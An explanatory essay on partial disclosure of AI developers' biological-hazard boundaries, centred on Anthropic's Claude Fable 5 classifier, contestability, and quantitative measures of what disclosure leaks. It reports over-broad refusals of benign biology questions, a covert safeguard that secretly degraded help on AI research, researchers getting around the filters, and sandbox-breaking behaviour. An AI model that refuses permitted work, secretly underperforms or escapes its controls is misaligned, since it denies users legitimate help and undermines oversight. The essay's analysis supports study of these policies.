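# Partial disclosure of the biological hazard boundaries in AI safeguards

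## What a biological hazard boundary is and who wants to see it

A biological hazard boundary is the line an AI developer draws between biological content its models may learn or give out and content they may not. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, draw these lines because much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help make vaccines or weapons. The restrictions also affect students, doctors and drug researchers, because some of the restricted content is part of ordinary science. How much of the boundary a developer should publish is disputed. A complete list would reach misusers as easily as critics, but if a developer published nothing, nobody outside the company could argue that the line is in the wrong place. Most developers publish some of the boundary and withhold the rest, which is called partial disclosure.

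### The forms a boundary takes

A demand to "publish the boundary" is ambiguous, because a developer can have the same boundary on file in at least five forms.

The most literal form of the boundary is an itemized list of topics, written at the level of detail used to enforce it. Each entry covers one narrow piece of knowledge rather than a whole field, so a critic can dispute individual entries. But a list doesn't settle how to treat a request that touches an entry only in passing. Written rules handle this better because they can state conditions and exceptions, for instance that a classroom explanation is allowed but a laboratory protocol is not. However, two careful readers may interpret the same rule differently. Labelled examples are sample requests and answers, each marked "allowed" or "blocked". They settle only the cases they contain, and they are awkward to publish because the blocked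 samples may contain the hazardous material itself.

A training-data filter works at an earlier stage, removing documents from the text used to train a model so that the model never learns their content. Because it removes whole documents, a filter that drops a long chapter because of one paragraph also removes the harmless remainder. The last form is a trained classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and triggers a block or a switch to a weaker model. Here the boundary lies in millions of numerical weights. Even the engineers who trained the classifier cannot read the boundary from those weights; they can only send in requests and observe how it responds.

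These forms can disagree with one another. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, runs two detectors on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. One is a resource-intensive classifier, and the other is a self-assessment, a short verdict that the model produces on each conversation right after answering. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The figures are Anthropic's own and cover every kind of harm, so they give no rate for biology.

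A written boundary can also go unenforced. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a news story about a document Anthropic published, Constantin (2026) reported that the company's bioweapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Someone who had read every rule in force during that time would still have misjudged what the models could give out, and to whom.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that no "bright lines" separate biological information that could only do harm from information that anyone may safely have, and described a "fuzzy penumbra" of intermediate hazard. They accepted that regulated activities need clear lines, but found it easy to imagine hazardous work that the US government's policy on dual-use research would miss, because it applied only to seven types of experiment on a fixed set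 of organisms. A list, a rulebook and a classifier each approximate a boundary that isn't sharp, so they are unlikely to coincide. A developer could publish any one of them and truthfully say that it had published its boundary, while leaving the others unknown.

### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a biological boundary that moved. Until its launch, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of queries related to bioweapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch announcement of 9 June 2026, gave two reasons why the company no longer trusted such a narrow selection. Anthropic had grown concerned about well-resourced malicious actors seeking help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, without explicit training for the task, the models predicted a step in the design of gene-therapy carriers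 better than specialised protein models did.

Anthropic made its biology and chemistry classifier very broad. When a request triggered the classifier, Anthropic sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified the user of the switch, which it calls a fallback. According to the launch announcement, this happened to "most requests" on biology and chemistry. Two months later, Anthropic described the same arrangement as having blocked almost all biology queries. The company acknowledged that the classifier would catch harmless questions, but argued that holding the model back until the classifier was more precise would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

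The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quoted one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the revision, which came on 7 August. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier constitution, the written rules used to generate the classifier's training data, and added detailed exemptions for benign uses. They asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. They then generated new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still "generally" flag harmful content and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly got through.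 Requests that the company considers dual-use, "including virology, toxicology, and molecular design", continued to fall back, now to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The announcement introduces the three fields with the word "including", so they are only examples of restricted areas. It does not give the complete set of headings or the text of the constitution. Anthropic also did not name the experts or report what they had objected to.

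Anthropic did publish a diagram of the boundary. Requests run from clearly benign on the left to clearly harmful on the right, with dual-use content between them. The classifier's line sits to the left of the point where dual-use content begins, so the classifier also blocks a band of requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin. It was very broad at launch, and the August update narrowed it but did not remove it.

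A developer might want such a margin because a harmful answer can be much worse than a needless block. Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful, answering a harmful request does harm *H*, and blocking a benign one does harm *B*. The expected harm is *pH* from answering and (1 − *p*)*B* from blocking, so blocking does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If a developer judges a harmful answer to be 999 times as bad as a needless block (a ratio invented for illustration), the threshold is one in a thousand, and it makes sense to block a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. The size of the margin depends entirely on this ratio, and Anthropic has not published one.

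A fallback does not mean that Anthropic regards the question as dangerous. The question may be dual-use under the constitution, it may be benign but inside the deliberate margin, or the classifier may have made a mistake. The remedy is to change the rule in the first case, shrink the margin in the second, and retrain the classifier in the third, but the user sees the same notice in all three.

The 85% figure is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic changed the rules and also improved the classifier's ability to apply them, and the figure combines both effects. It is also not quite clear what was counted. In August, the figure referred to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version, described it as a drop in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, with life sciences research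 and development still going to the Opus models. The two statements are compatible if most of the blocked traffic was elementary, which seems likely. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions alongside the September release, but this was the August reduction, not a second one.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the company's claims that Fable 5.2 produces about 40% fewer biology blocks than version 5.1 and that its safeguards are as robust as before. Together with the earlier reduction, this would leave about 9% of the blocks at launch, but that is a rough estimate because the two reductions were measured differently. The classifiers still stop most biology research tasks. A toxicologist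 who reads all these announcements can tell that the boundary has twice moved to allow more biology questions, but not whether it now allows hers.

### Information hazards, and the case for each extreme

The usual argument against publishing the list rests on the idea of an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2011. As Lewis and colleagues quote his definition, it is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This excludes false rumours, but it can include information that is harmless to most people if somebody could use it to do damage.

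A list of forbidden topics can reveal hazardous information even if it contains no instructions. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the most hazardous pieces are the hardest to find. An accurate itemized list would identify those pieces. The underlying facts may be scattered through thousands of open papers, but a reader of the list would no longer have to work out which of them worry specialists. A developer's list might also reveal where its model would be useful to a weapon maker, if the company restricts topics because the model gives real help with them.

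The case for full publication starts with the precise lists that are already public. The US government publishes its list of select agents, and the Australia Group, an association of states that coordinates export controls, publishes one of pathogens and toxins. Another list might add little to these, and secrecy can do harm that goes unnoticed. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins supposedly could not neutralise, and the journal agreed to let them withhold its genetic sequence. According to Lewis and colleagues, the restriction limited the number of groups that could work on a remedy. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims, including the claim about antitoxins that had been the reason for withholding the sequence. The episode supports publishing the names of restricted items more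 than it supports publishing their contents, because other researchers knew what had been withheld and could ask for it and check it. If an AI boundary is unpublished, an overcautious entry could stand for years because nobody who might refute it would know it existed.

The case for full secrecy rests on the fact that a developer cannot take a publication back. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating one usually does more harm than overestimating it, and they give historical examples in which expressing fear was enough to do damage. Japan took Western states' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that such weapons were worth having, and American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Neither case involved a published recipe, and if general alarm can direct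 attention in this way, a precise list from a company with expert knowledge ought to do so more effectively. The examples are brief, however, and don't show how far either programme would have got otherwise. They also count against published headings almost as much as against published items, which is further than most advocates of secrecy want to go. Anyone who fully accepted them would have to hide that the boundary exists, which is hard to do when the product notifies users each time they cross it.

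How much a list would help a misuser depends on who they are. Lewis and colleagues think easily discovered hazards can be shared fairly freely when adversaries are few and sophisticated, because such people already know them or soon will. Publication is riskier when adversaries are numerous and unsophisticated, because many of them would never have had the idea on their own. Anthropic justified its wide boundary in June by pointing to well-resourced actors. By this reasoning, a bare list of topics would teach these actors the least biology, although they might still value what it reveals about the model's strengths.

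### Who is asking

The public has little use for an itemized list. People want assurance that a chatbot will not help with a weapon, and they want it to answer their questions about a blood test.

Blocked users want more, starting with being told that they were blocked. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard in a different field, AI development, that made the model give less effective help without telling the user. Within two days of the launch, an outcry had led the company to apologise and make the safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Willison welcomed this but added that dropping the restriction entirely would have been better. Complaints from blocked users tend to follow roughly the same order, asking first for notice, then for a reason, then for a change. Other users leave, and the founder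 of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

Independent researchers want to test whether the boundary is in the right place. They need individual items or labelled cases, because nobody can show that a heading like "virology" is wrong. Auditors compare the boundary on paper with the boundary in operation, looking for gaps such as the contractor exchanges without classifiers. They may need to see everything to do this, but they need to publish very little of it.

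Governments want assurance that the safeguards hold, and they have the power to insist on it. According to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*, the US government imposed export controls shortly after Fable 5's launch because researchers had found a way around the filters, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted them at the end of June. A government may also hold classified knowledge about which topics matter, and would not want a company to publish a list that reveals it.

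Would-be misusers want to know what is worth looking for and where the restrictions stop. They are not easy to tell apart from the others who want to see the boundary. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). People with scientific training can therefore belong to the audience that most needs to see the boundary or to the one that most should not see it, and a published document reaches both.

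Four designs are meant to inform the other audiences without informing the misusers. A developer can publish the categories and principles behind the boundary but withhold the specific items. It can publish the decision procedure, including who places a topic inside the boundary, on what evidence and by which steps, but not the resulting boundary. It can show vetted researchers more of the boundary, or unlock more of the model for them, as Anthropic has begun to do with a verification programme for life scientists (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Or it can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short value computed from the secret list that does not reveal the list but would expose any later attempt to replace it.

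## What it takes to contest a boundary

Contestability is the ability of an affected person to learn of a restriction, argue against it with relevant reasons, and get an answer from someone who can change it. For a biological hazard boundary, that ability depends on five conditions:

1. Notice that a restriction applied to her.
2. A reason specific enough for her to answer.
3. Evidence that she can argue with.
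4. A reviewer with the power to change the result.
5. A reply to what she argued.

All five conditions must hold. If a company gives notice, reasons and evidence but sends complaints to a support desk that has no say over the classifier, a blocked biologist's argument will have no effect, however good it is. A biologist who gets a proper hearing has contested the restriction even if she loses.

Most of the thinking on how to contest a decision comes from law. CISAC's *Challenging the Machine*, which presents a 2024 report on AI in government, notes that the US Constitution's Due Process Clause requires a wide range of government decisions to be contestable, and that the Supreme Court requires notice people can understand. The clause does not bind a private company such as Anthropic. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions,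 modelled on due process. The European Union already recognises such a right for some automated decisions, although blocking a chatbot question is probably not significant enough to qualify.

Kaminski and Urban sort contestation systems along two axes. Lawmakers can fix the details in advance, such as deadlines for complaints and responses, or leave them to whoever interprets the law later. They can also focus on procedure or give people substantive rights. The five conditions are purely procedural, so they give the biologist a hearing but don't establish when she is entitled to win. Establishing that would take a further promise from the developer, such as never to block what an undergraduate textbook contains.

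They also don't require an independent reviewer. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, goes further and asks for accessible challenges, impartial review, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. He also doubts how much even a good appeals system can settle. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews content moderation, can make the company's decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta should hold that power. An appeals panel at an AI developer would have the same limitation.

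In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence that justifies starting a review from evidence that justifies overturning the decision, and they require only the first. This lower standard also suits hazard boundaries, because the developer holds nearly all the facts and a user who had to prove an error to get a review would almost never get one.

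### Transparency, explanation, audit and proof

A boundary can be transparent without being contestable. If a developer publishes its full itemized list but accepts no complaints, anyone can see that topic 17 is on it, but a researcher who can show that the topic is harmless has no way to submit that evidence to the developer.

An explanation of a decision is not always enough to contest it, although policy texts often treat explainability as the way to contestability. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) defines explainability as providing information about a system's logic, parameters and purposes. A common method is the counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the result, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking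 Algorithmic Contestability* that such explanations can reveal an error somewhere near a person's case, but don't give sufficient grounds for overturning the decision about her.

The explanation gives the loan applicant recourse, a way to get a better decision next time by changing something about herself. She takes the bank's rule as given. With a hazard boundary, this kind of explanation has the further problem that telling a user what change would have got her request through also tells a misuser. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. That seems sensible for loans, but with a biology classifier it would officially permit some probing. A developer would do better to name the rule it applied than the change that would have got the request past the classifier.

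An audit can also leave out the people affected, since an auditor might certify that the classifier follows the written rules without hearing from any blocked users. Verifiability gives those users even less opportunity to object. A cryptographic commitment would let outsiders check that a developer has not altered its list since January, but the check would not show whether topic 17 was a mistake to begin with.

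### What a person can challenge

People who object to a boundary may be objecting to quite different things, and they need different information for each.

| Object of challenge | Typical claim | What the challenger needs to know | What the reviewer must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | "You wrongly blocked my request" | Which rule the developer applied to her request | The result for that request |
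| A rule | "You should not restrict this topic" | The entry or rule, and the reason for it | The list or the written rules |
| The procedure | "The wrong people decided, or on poor evidence" | Who decided, by what steps and on what evidence | How the developer decides |
| Consistency | "You treated others differently" | Comparable requests and their results | Either result, or the rule behind them |

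A person can be right that her request was harmless and still have no case against the decision to block it. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively incorrect if it is wrong about the fact the decision-maker cares about, which here is whether the request was harmful. They call it epistemically incorrect if it departs from what the available information warrants, given the risk the decision-maker has chosen to accept. For a classifier, that risk is the probability of harm above which the developer blocks a request.

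Under the hypothetical threshold of one in a thousand used earlier, a vaccine researcher's harmless request would be blocked if the information available to the classifier gave it a two in a thousand probability of being harmful. The block would be correct under the developer's policy even though her request was harmless. She could still get the block reversed by supplying information that the request didn't contain, such as proof of where she works. Otherwise, she would have to challenge the threshold itself.

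Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision: incorrect information about the person, neglected information that would outweigh the rest (such as a researcher's place of work), and disagreement among equally well-supported models about the same case. A blocked user might supply either of the first two, but she needs the developer's help to supply the third, because only the developer can run her request through alternative classifiers.

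Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a summary of the report on government AI, notes that a challenge to a single decision can uncover a systemic error. This only works if the reviewer looks beyond the individual case.

Someone can challenge the procedure without knowing any item on the list. If the developer has disclosed who took part, for example, they can object that no toxicologist did. Consistency is difficult for one person to challenge because the evidence is in other people's conversations. Even if a colleague sent the same request and got an answer, the difference may have a legitimate cause. The colleague may have used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted.

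### Three cases

Suppose the vaccine researcher sends Fable 5 a request on topic 17, and Anthropic's classifier diverts it to a weaker model. Something similar happened in June 2026. Silicon Canals reported that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation's Global Health Division, found the classifier firing at the start of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even when the only input was "Hello". The classifier may have been reacting to other material in the session, but a user who sees only the notice cannot find out.

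The researcher is told that her request was blocked, but not specifically why. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), Anthropic told users that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work in coding, cybersecurity or biology. She can hardly dispute this explanation, since Anthropic already concedes that the block may be a mistake. She can offer her request and her credentials as evidence, but she can't see the rule. Anthropic can change the rule, and it asked experts for feedback before the August revision, but consulting chosen experts is different from offering an appeal to anyone who was blocked. If she joins a verified-access programme instead, she may get her answer. That gives her recourse, but the rule stays the same for everyone outside the programme.

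The removal of a topic from training data is harder to contest. The model answers poorly or not at all, and the researcher cannot tell whether the gap is deliberate. The developer dropped the documents months before she asked, so there is no decision about her in particular to overturn. A reviewer could not restore the knowledge on request, because that would require further training or a new model. An individual right modelled on due process is therefore poorly suited to this situation.

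The rule and the procedure remain open to challenge, and a public announcement could give everyone notice of them at once. The challenger might then be a professional society rather than a single user. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for recognising several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. But even a group would need to know roughly what the developer removed before it could show that the removal included harmless material.

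The remaining case, the hidden safeguard that Fable 5 launched with in June 2026, covered frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, rather than biology. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user who got a disappointing answer could not know whether the limits had affected it, so nobody could challenge individual decisions.

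Yet the paragraph was enough to prompt protest, and the critics objected to different things. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected to the procedure of losing access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the inconsistency of Anthropic using its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, objected to the rule itself, arguing that it would hamper AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

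Anthropic responded to the protest the day after the launch by promising users a fallback notice and API developers a stated reason, but it kept the restriction. It made these concessions without a formal appeal, but the protest relied on people with large audiences and on a rule that Anthropic had already put in writing.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The company now called hiding the safeguard the wrong tradeoff and warned of more false positives while it refined the visible version. If that account is accurate, disclosing a safeguard can cause it to flag more innocent requests.

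### The protest against the biology blocks

The biology blocks were visible from the start, so users could collect examples. Silicon Canals cited tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines went to the weaker model. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, NDTV Profit reported that users had posted many screenshots of similar blocks. One user had asked how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and the physician Derya Unutmaz had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

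An anonymous biologist made a more probing criticism in a guest blog post, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. Anthropic had justified its blocks partly by tests of what the model could do in biology, but outsiders could not see the test inputs, the model's outputs or the grading. The biologist then examined a different Anthropic benchmark, BioMysteryBench, which anyone can obtain after a short application, and reported finding several errors within an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were from a mouse. These errors are weak evidence about the hidden tests, which the biologist admitted "could be perfectly fine", but better evidence that outsiders can find mistakes when a developer gives them access.

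Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August, but none of the evidence establishes that the protest caused the change. On launch day, Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune that the company was already working on improvements to the safeguards. Anthropic later described the broad classifier as only a starting point. The complaints may have sped up the work or changed its priorities, but Anthropic could have made the same revision without them.

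Whatever the cause, the protest contested the boundary only in a limited way. Critics had notice, and they had examples so elementary that everyone could see the mistake without a list. That let them attack the width of the safety margin, but not the restriction of a specialised topic in virology, where a screenshot of a blocked question is not evidence to a reader who cannot judge the hazard. The August revision left virology restricted. Anthropic published a general response, which admitted that some false positives would "inevitably remain", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, but a toxicologist who objected to one particular rule still had no reply to that objection.

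### When the reasons are hazardous too

A developer might tell the toxicologist that it cannot give its reasons because they are themselves an information hazard. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish objected to this kind of answer in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum some years before the dispute over Fable 5. In their experience, people who called out "Info hazard!" ended conversations about biological risk "by fiat", even when the information was already available. An objector cannot rebut reasons she is not allowed to hear, so withholding them protects mistaken claims of hazard as well as correct ones.

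Secrecy can also hide restrictions that are too weak. The post describes how, in 1972, a graduate student mentioned a planned experiment to others. This led an outside scientist to question her supervisor about a danger that the laboratory had not fully thought through. The scientist could object only because he had heard of the plan.

Gregory Lewis, lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, replied in the comments. He largely agreed with the post about which areas were risky to discuss, but said that information hazards were often not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity is a mature field with powerful stakeholders, he argued, and a clumsy newcomer can alienate them even on a topic that is safe to discuss. He may well be right, but this strengthens the original complaint when it is applied to an AI boundary. If people who cite hazards are sometimes protecting relationships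 or reputations, an outsider has more reason to ask which motive applies.

Lewis also suggested, more usefully, that it can be worth running a judgement past someone else, since hazards are hard to judge and people make mistakes. Crawford and colleagues likewise accept that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit of sharing an idea. A developer could therefore give its full reasons to a trusted reviewer and a shorter version to the objector. She would have to argue without seeing all the reasons, and the reviewer might miss a point that only a specialist in her field would notice, but someone with the power to remove a mistaken entry would at least examine it.

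Many objections would require even less information. The developer could tell a blocked user whether her request broke a rule, fell inside the safety margin or was misclassified, without explaining why topic 17 is dangerous. But telling a misuser that a request broke a rule would confirm that topic 17 is restricted.

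## How to measure what a disclosure gives away

A misuser who hears that topic 17 is on a developer's list knows more about the boundary than before. Computer scientists can calculate how much more with quantitative information flow, a method they developed for leaks from computer systems. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. An adversary begins with a probability for each possible value of a secret. She then observes something the system does, such as rejecting a password, and revises her probabilities. Leakage is how much better she can infer the secret after the observation than before it.

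For a hazard boundary, the secret is the itemized list and the observation is whatever the developer discloses. The usual measure of the adversary's uncertainty is Shannon entropy, counted in bits. It is the average number of yes-or-no questions she would need to identify the secret if she chose them as well as possible. The best question splits the remaining possibilities into two equally likely halves. A secret with eight equally likely values therefore takes three questions and has three bits of entropy, and each bit that leaks halves the number of possibilities left.

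### A thousand numbered topics

Suppose specialists have divided the sensitive parts of biology into 1,000 candidate topics, and a developer secretly restricts 40 of them. Outsiders know both numbers but not which 40 topics the developer chose, so they regard every selection as equally likely. There are 1000!/(40! × 960!), or about 2^238, ways to choose 40 topics from 1,000, so keeping the selection fully secret withholds about 238 bits of information.

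Now suppose the developer reveals whether one randomly chosen topic, say topic 17, is on the list. An outsider had given that topic a 4% chance of being listed. An answer with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so less likely answers carry more information.

- "Topic 17 is on the list" had a probability of 0.04 and carries 4.64 bits.
- "Topic 17 is not on the list" had a probability of 0.96 and carries 0.06 bits.
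- The average answer carries 0.04 × 4.64 + 0.96 × 0.06, or 0.24 bits.

A thousand answers at 0.24 bits each would total about 242 bits, slightly more than the secret contains. The sum is too high because later answers are partly predictable. For example, someone who has already found all 40 topics learns nothing from asking about the rest.

The figure of 238 bits is also a maximum, because real topics are related. An outsider who knew that topic 17 was on the list would suspect closely related topics too. Each answer would then help to predict others, so the developer would have less than 238 bits to hide.

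### What the adversary is trying to do

Entropy can overstate how safe a secret is. Alvim and colleagues point out that it can be very high even when an adversary has a good chance of guessing the whole secret on the first try. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer copied a rival's published list, and otherwise has no idea which topics it chose. The entropy is still about 120 bits, but she has a 50% chance of naming all 40 topics correctly.

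A misuser also rarely needs the whole list. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced a measure that takes the adversary's goal into account. A gain function assigns a benefit to each guess she might make, so it can represent someone who wants only part of the secret or has several attempts. The leakage is the increase in her expected benefit.

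A misuser who wants to find a single restricted topic succeeds 4% of the time if she picks at random. Once the developer confirms that topic 17 is on the list, she succeeds every time. The confirmation reveals less than 2% of the 238 bits but makes her 25 times as likely to succeed.

If she can instead ask about one topic of her choice, her chance of success rises only to 7.8% on average, because the answer will usually be no and she will have to guess among the other 999. The average is a fair way to judge a policy of answering questions, but a poor way to judge a particular sentence in an announcement, because the developer already knows which answer that sentence would give. Alvim and colleagues conclude that no single measure of leakage suits every situation, and a developer would need at least these two.

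### Bits and harm

All the measures so far treat the 40 restricted topics as interchangeable. Jamroga and Tabatabaei, in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, object to counting every leak regardless of how serious its consequences are. They propose comparing two flows of information by how much harm each lets the adversary do. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider (2014), in *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, give the example of a bank record containing a ten-digit PIN and a ten-digit telephone number. Leaking either would reveal ten digits, but only the PIN would let a thief into the account. They therefore assign each part of a secret a worth, which can represent the damage that disclosing it would do.

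The numbered topics can also have weights, and the ones here are invented. A total of 100 danger points represents all the harm that misusers could do with the 40 topics beyond what public sources already make possible. Topic 17 carries 55 points, and nine other topics carry 5 each. The remaining 30 carry none, because a public control list already names exactly those 30. The misuser in this example has read that list and has the resources to pursue one topic.

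| What the developer reveals | Bits about the list | Danger points the misuser can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.1 |
| The 30 topics that are also on the public control list | 161 | 0.1 |
| All 40 topics, in numerical order | 238 | 10 |
| "Topic 17 is the most dangerous" | 4.6 | 55 |

If the developer reveals nothing, the misuser picks one of the 970 topics that are not on the public control list and gets about 0.1 points on average, because 100 points are spread over those topics. Revealing the 30 publicly controlled topics gives away two-thirds of the bits but doesn't help her. If the developer reveals the full list, she can cross out those 30 and choose among the remaining ten, which gives her 10 points on average.

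The last disclosure is by far the most harmful, although only silence reveals fewer bits about the list. It helps the misuser because it passes on the specialists' judgement about where to look. A developer that published "a few of the most serious examples" to illustrate its boundary might therefore do more damage than one that published the whole list without comment. The ordering depends on the misuser's resources, however. A misuser who could pursue ten topics would collect all 100 points from the full list.

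Real weights would be hard to set. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider note that a seemingly unimportant piece of information can predict an important one, as when a person's postcode, date of birth and gender together reveal who they are. An apparently harmless topic could likewise point to a related dangerous one, and its weight should reflect that. A developer that wrote down accurate weights would also have created a list of topics ranked by danger, which would be more hazardous than the document it was trying to protect.

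### What the misuser already knows

The calculation of 238 bits assumed an outsider who knew nothing about the developer's choices, but real misusers can make some good guesses. A developer is likely to restrict much of what the public control lists contain. An outsider who correctly assumes that the developer restricts all 30 publicly controlled topics has only ten restricted topics left to find among the other 970. That leaves about 77 bits, and she would learn nothing from an announcement confirming the 30. Visible refusals also reveal part of the boundary to anyone who uses the model.

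Lewis and colleagues apply the same standard to hazardous information in general. They write that information should add significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available sources already provide to count as highly risky. A developer that treated everything on its list as equally sensitive would overestimate the risk of publishing the items that are already widely known.

The misuser's existing beliefs may also be wrong. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) describes an attacker who expects a password to be A, tries it and fails. He now thinks B and C are equally likely. If he had been nearly certain of A, he is now less certain of the password, although he has learned something true and is closer to it. Simply comparing entropy before and after the attempt would count this as negative leakage.

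A disclosure about a hazard boundary could have the same effect. Suppose a misuser is confident that the developer copied the public control list, and then learns that topic 17 is also restricted. She becomes less sure of what else is on the list, but she has found the most dangerous entry. A developer estimating leakage therefore has to consider what misusers probably believe, as well as what they could have looked up.

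### Novices and experts

How much a misuser knows depends partly on training. The best recent evidence about trained users is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that they intended harm. None of the cases involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models.

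Anthropic's safeguards had very different effects in the five cases. In the first, the classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application, although Claude later gave editorial help with the same line of research. In the second, the classifiers limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged had mainly given clerical help with analysis and study design. In the third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application about weakening a virus, and the classifier did not block the work.

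The last two researchers worked on toxins, largely with therapeutic aims, and met little resistance from the classifier. Anthropic says this was by design, because it had built the classifier to keep novices away from information about known biological weapons, while these scientists were developing new compounds that could become either medicines or toxic agents. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and that it would also need to vet users.

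These scientists wanted help with existing research programmes, so an itemized list would have been useful to them mainly for showing what the model would still assist with. In the numbered example, "topic 300 is not on the list" carries only 0.06 bits, but that may be all that a specialist in topic 300 wants to know. A novice looking for ideas would learn almost nothing from that answer and much more from being told that topic 17 is on the list. The danger points above apply to the novice's situation. For an expert, a developer would have to weight the unrestricted topics instead.

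The five cases don't show that experts are the greater danger. Anthropic chose them as illustrations from the activity it had detected on its own service. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This kind of search finds professional researchers because it covers the institutions where they work, and it cannot show how many novices would have acted on a published list.

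Harvard's Belfer Center puts more emphasis on people with less skill. It considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, because language models can help users search the literature and reason through laboratory protocols. This makes a pointer to a dangerous topic more valuable. A novice who once could do nothing with the name of a topic might now get some of the missing expertise from a model, perhaps one whose developer draws the boundary elsewhere.

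### How experts judge the cost

Biosecurity experts disagree about how much harm such pointers do. *Anonymous answers*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, presents eleven unsigned replies from people working in the field. One respondent argued that an adversary who can exploit new biotechnology can also read the scientific literature, so mentioning a theoretical danger gives that person no new idea. The respondent added that anyone who did find the idea new would lack the skill to use it, or would find it very hard.

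This argument works well for the two extremes. It is weaker for a person with some training who has never thought of the idea, and weaker still if AI models can supply part of the missing skill. These readers probably gain the most from an itemized list.

Another expert worried about attention hazards, where publicity about a threat might inspire people to pursue it, and gave the example of the early 1940s, when even the possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. A third thought that most of this inspiration came from exaggerated stories, and that an honest account of how slow, expensive and difficult weapons work is would discourage a lone attacker. That is a reason to discuss biological threats openly, but a bare list of restricted topics would not include such an account.

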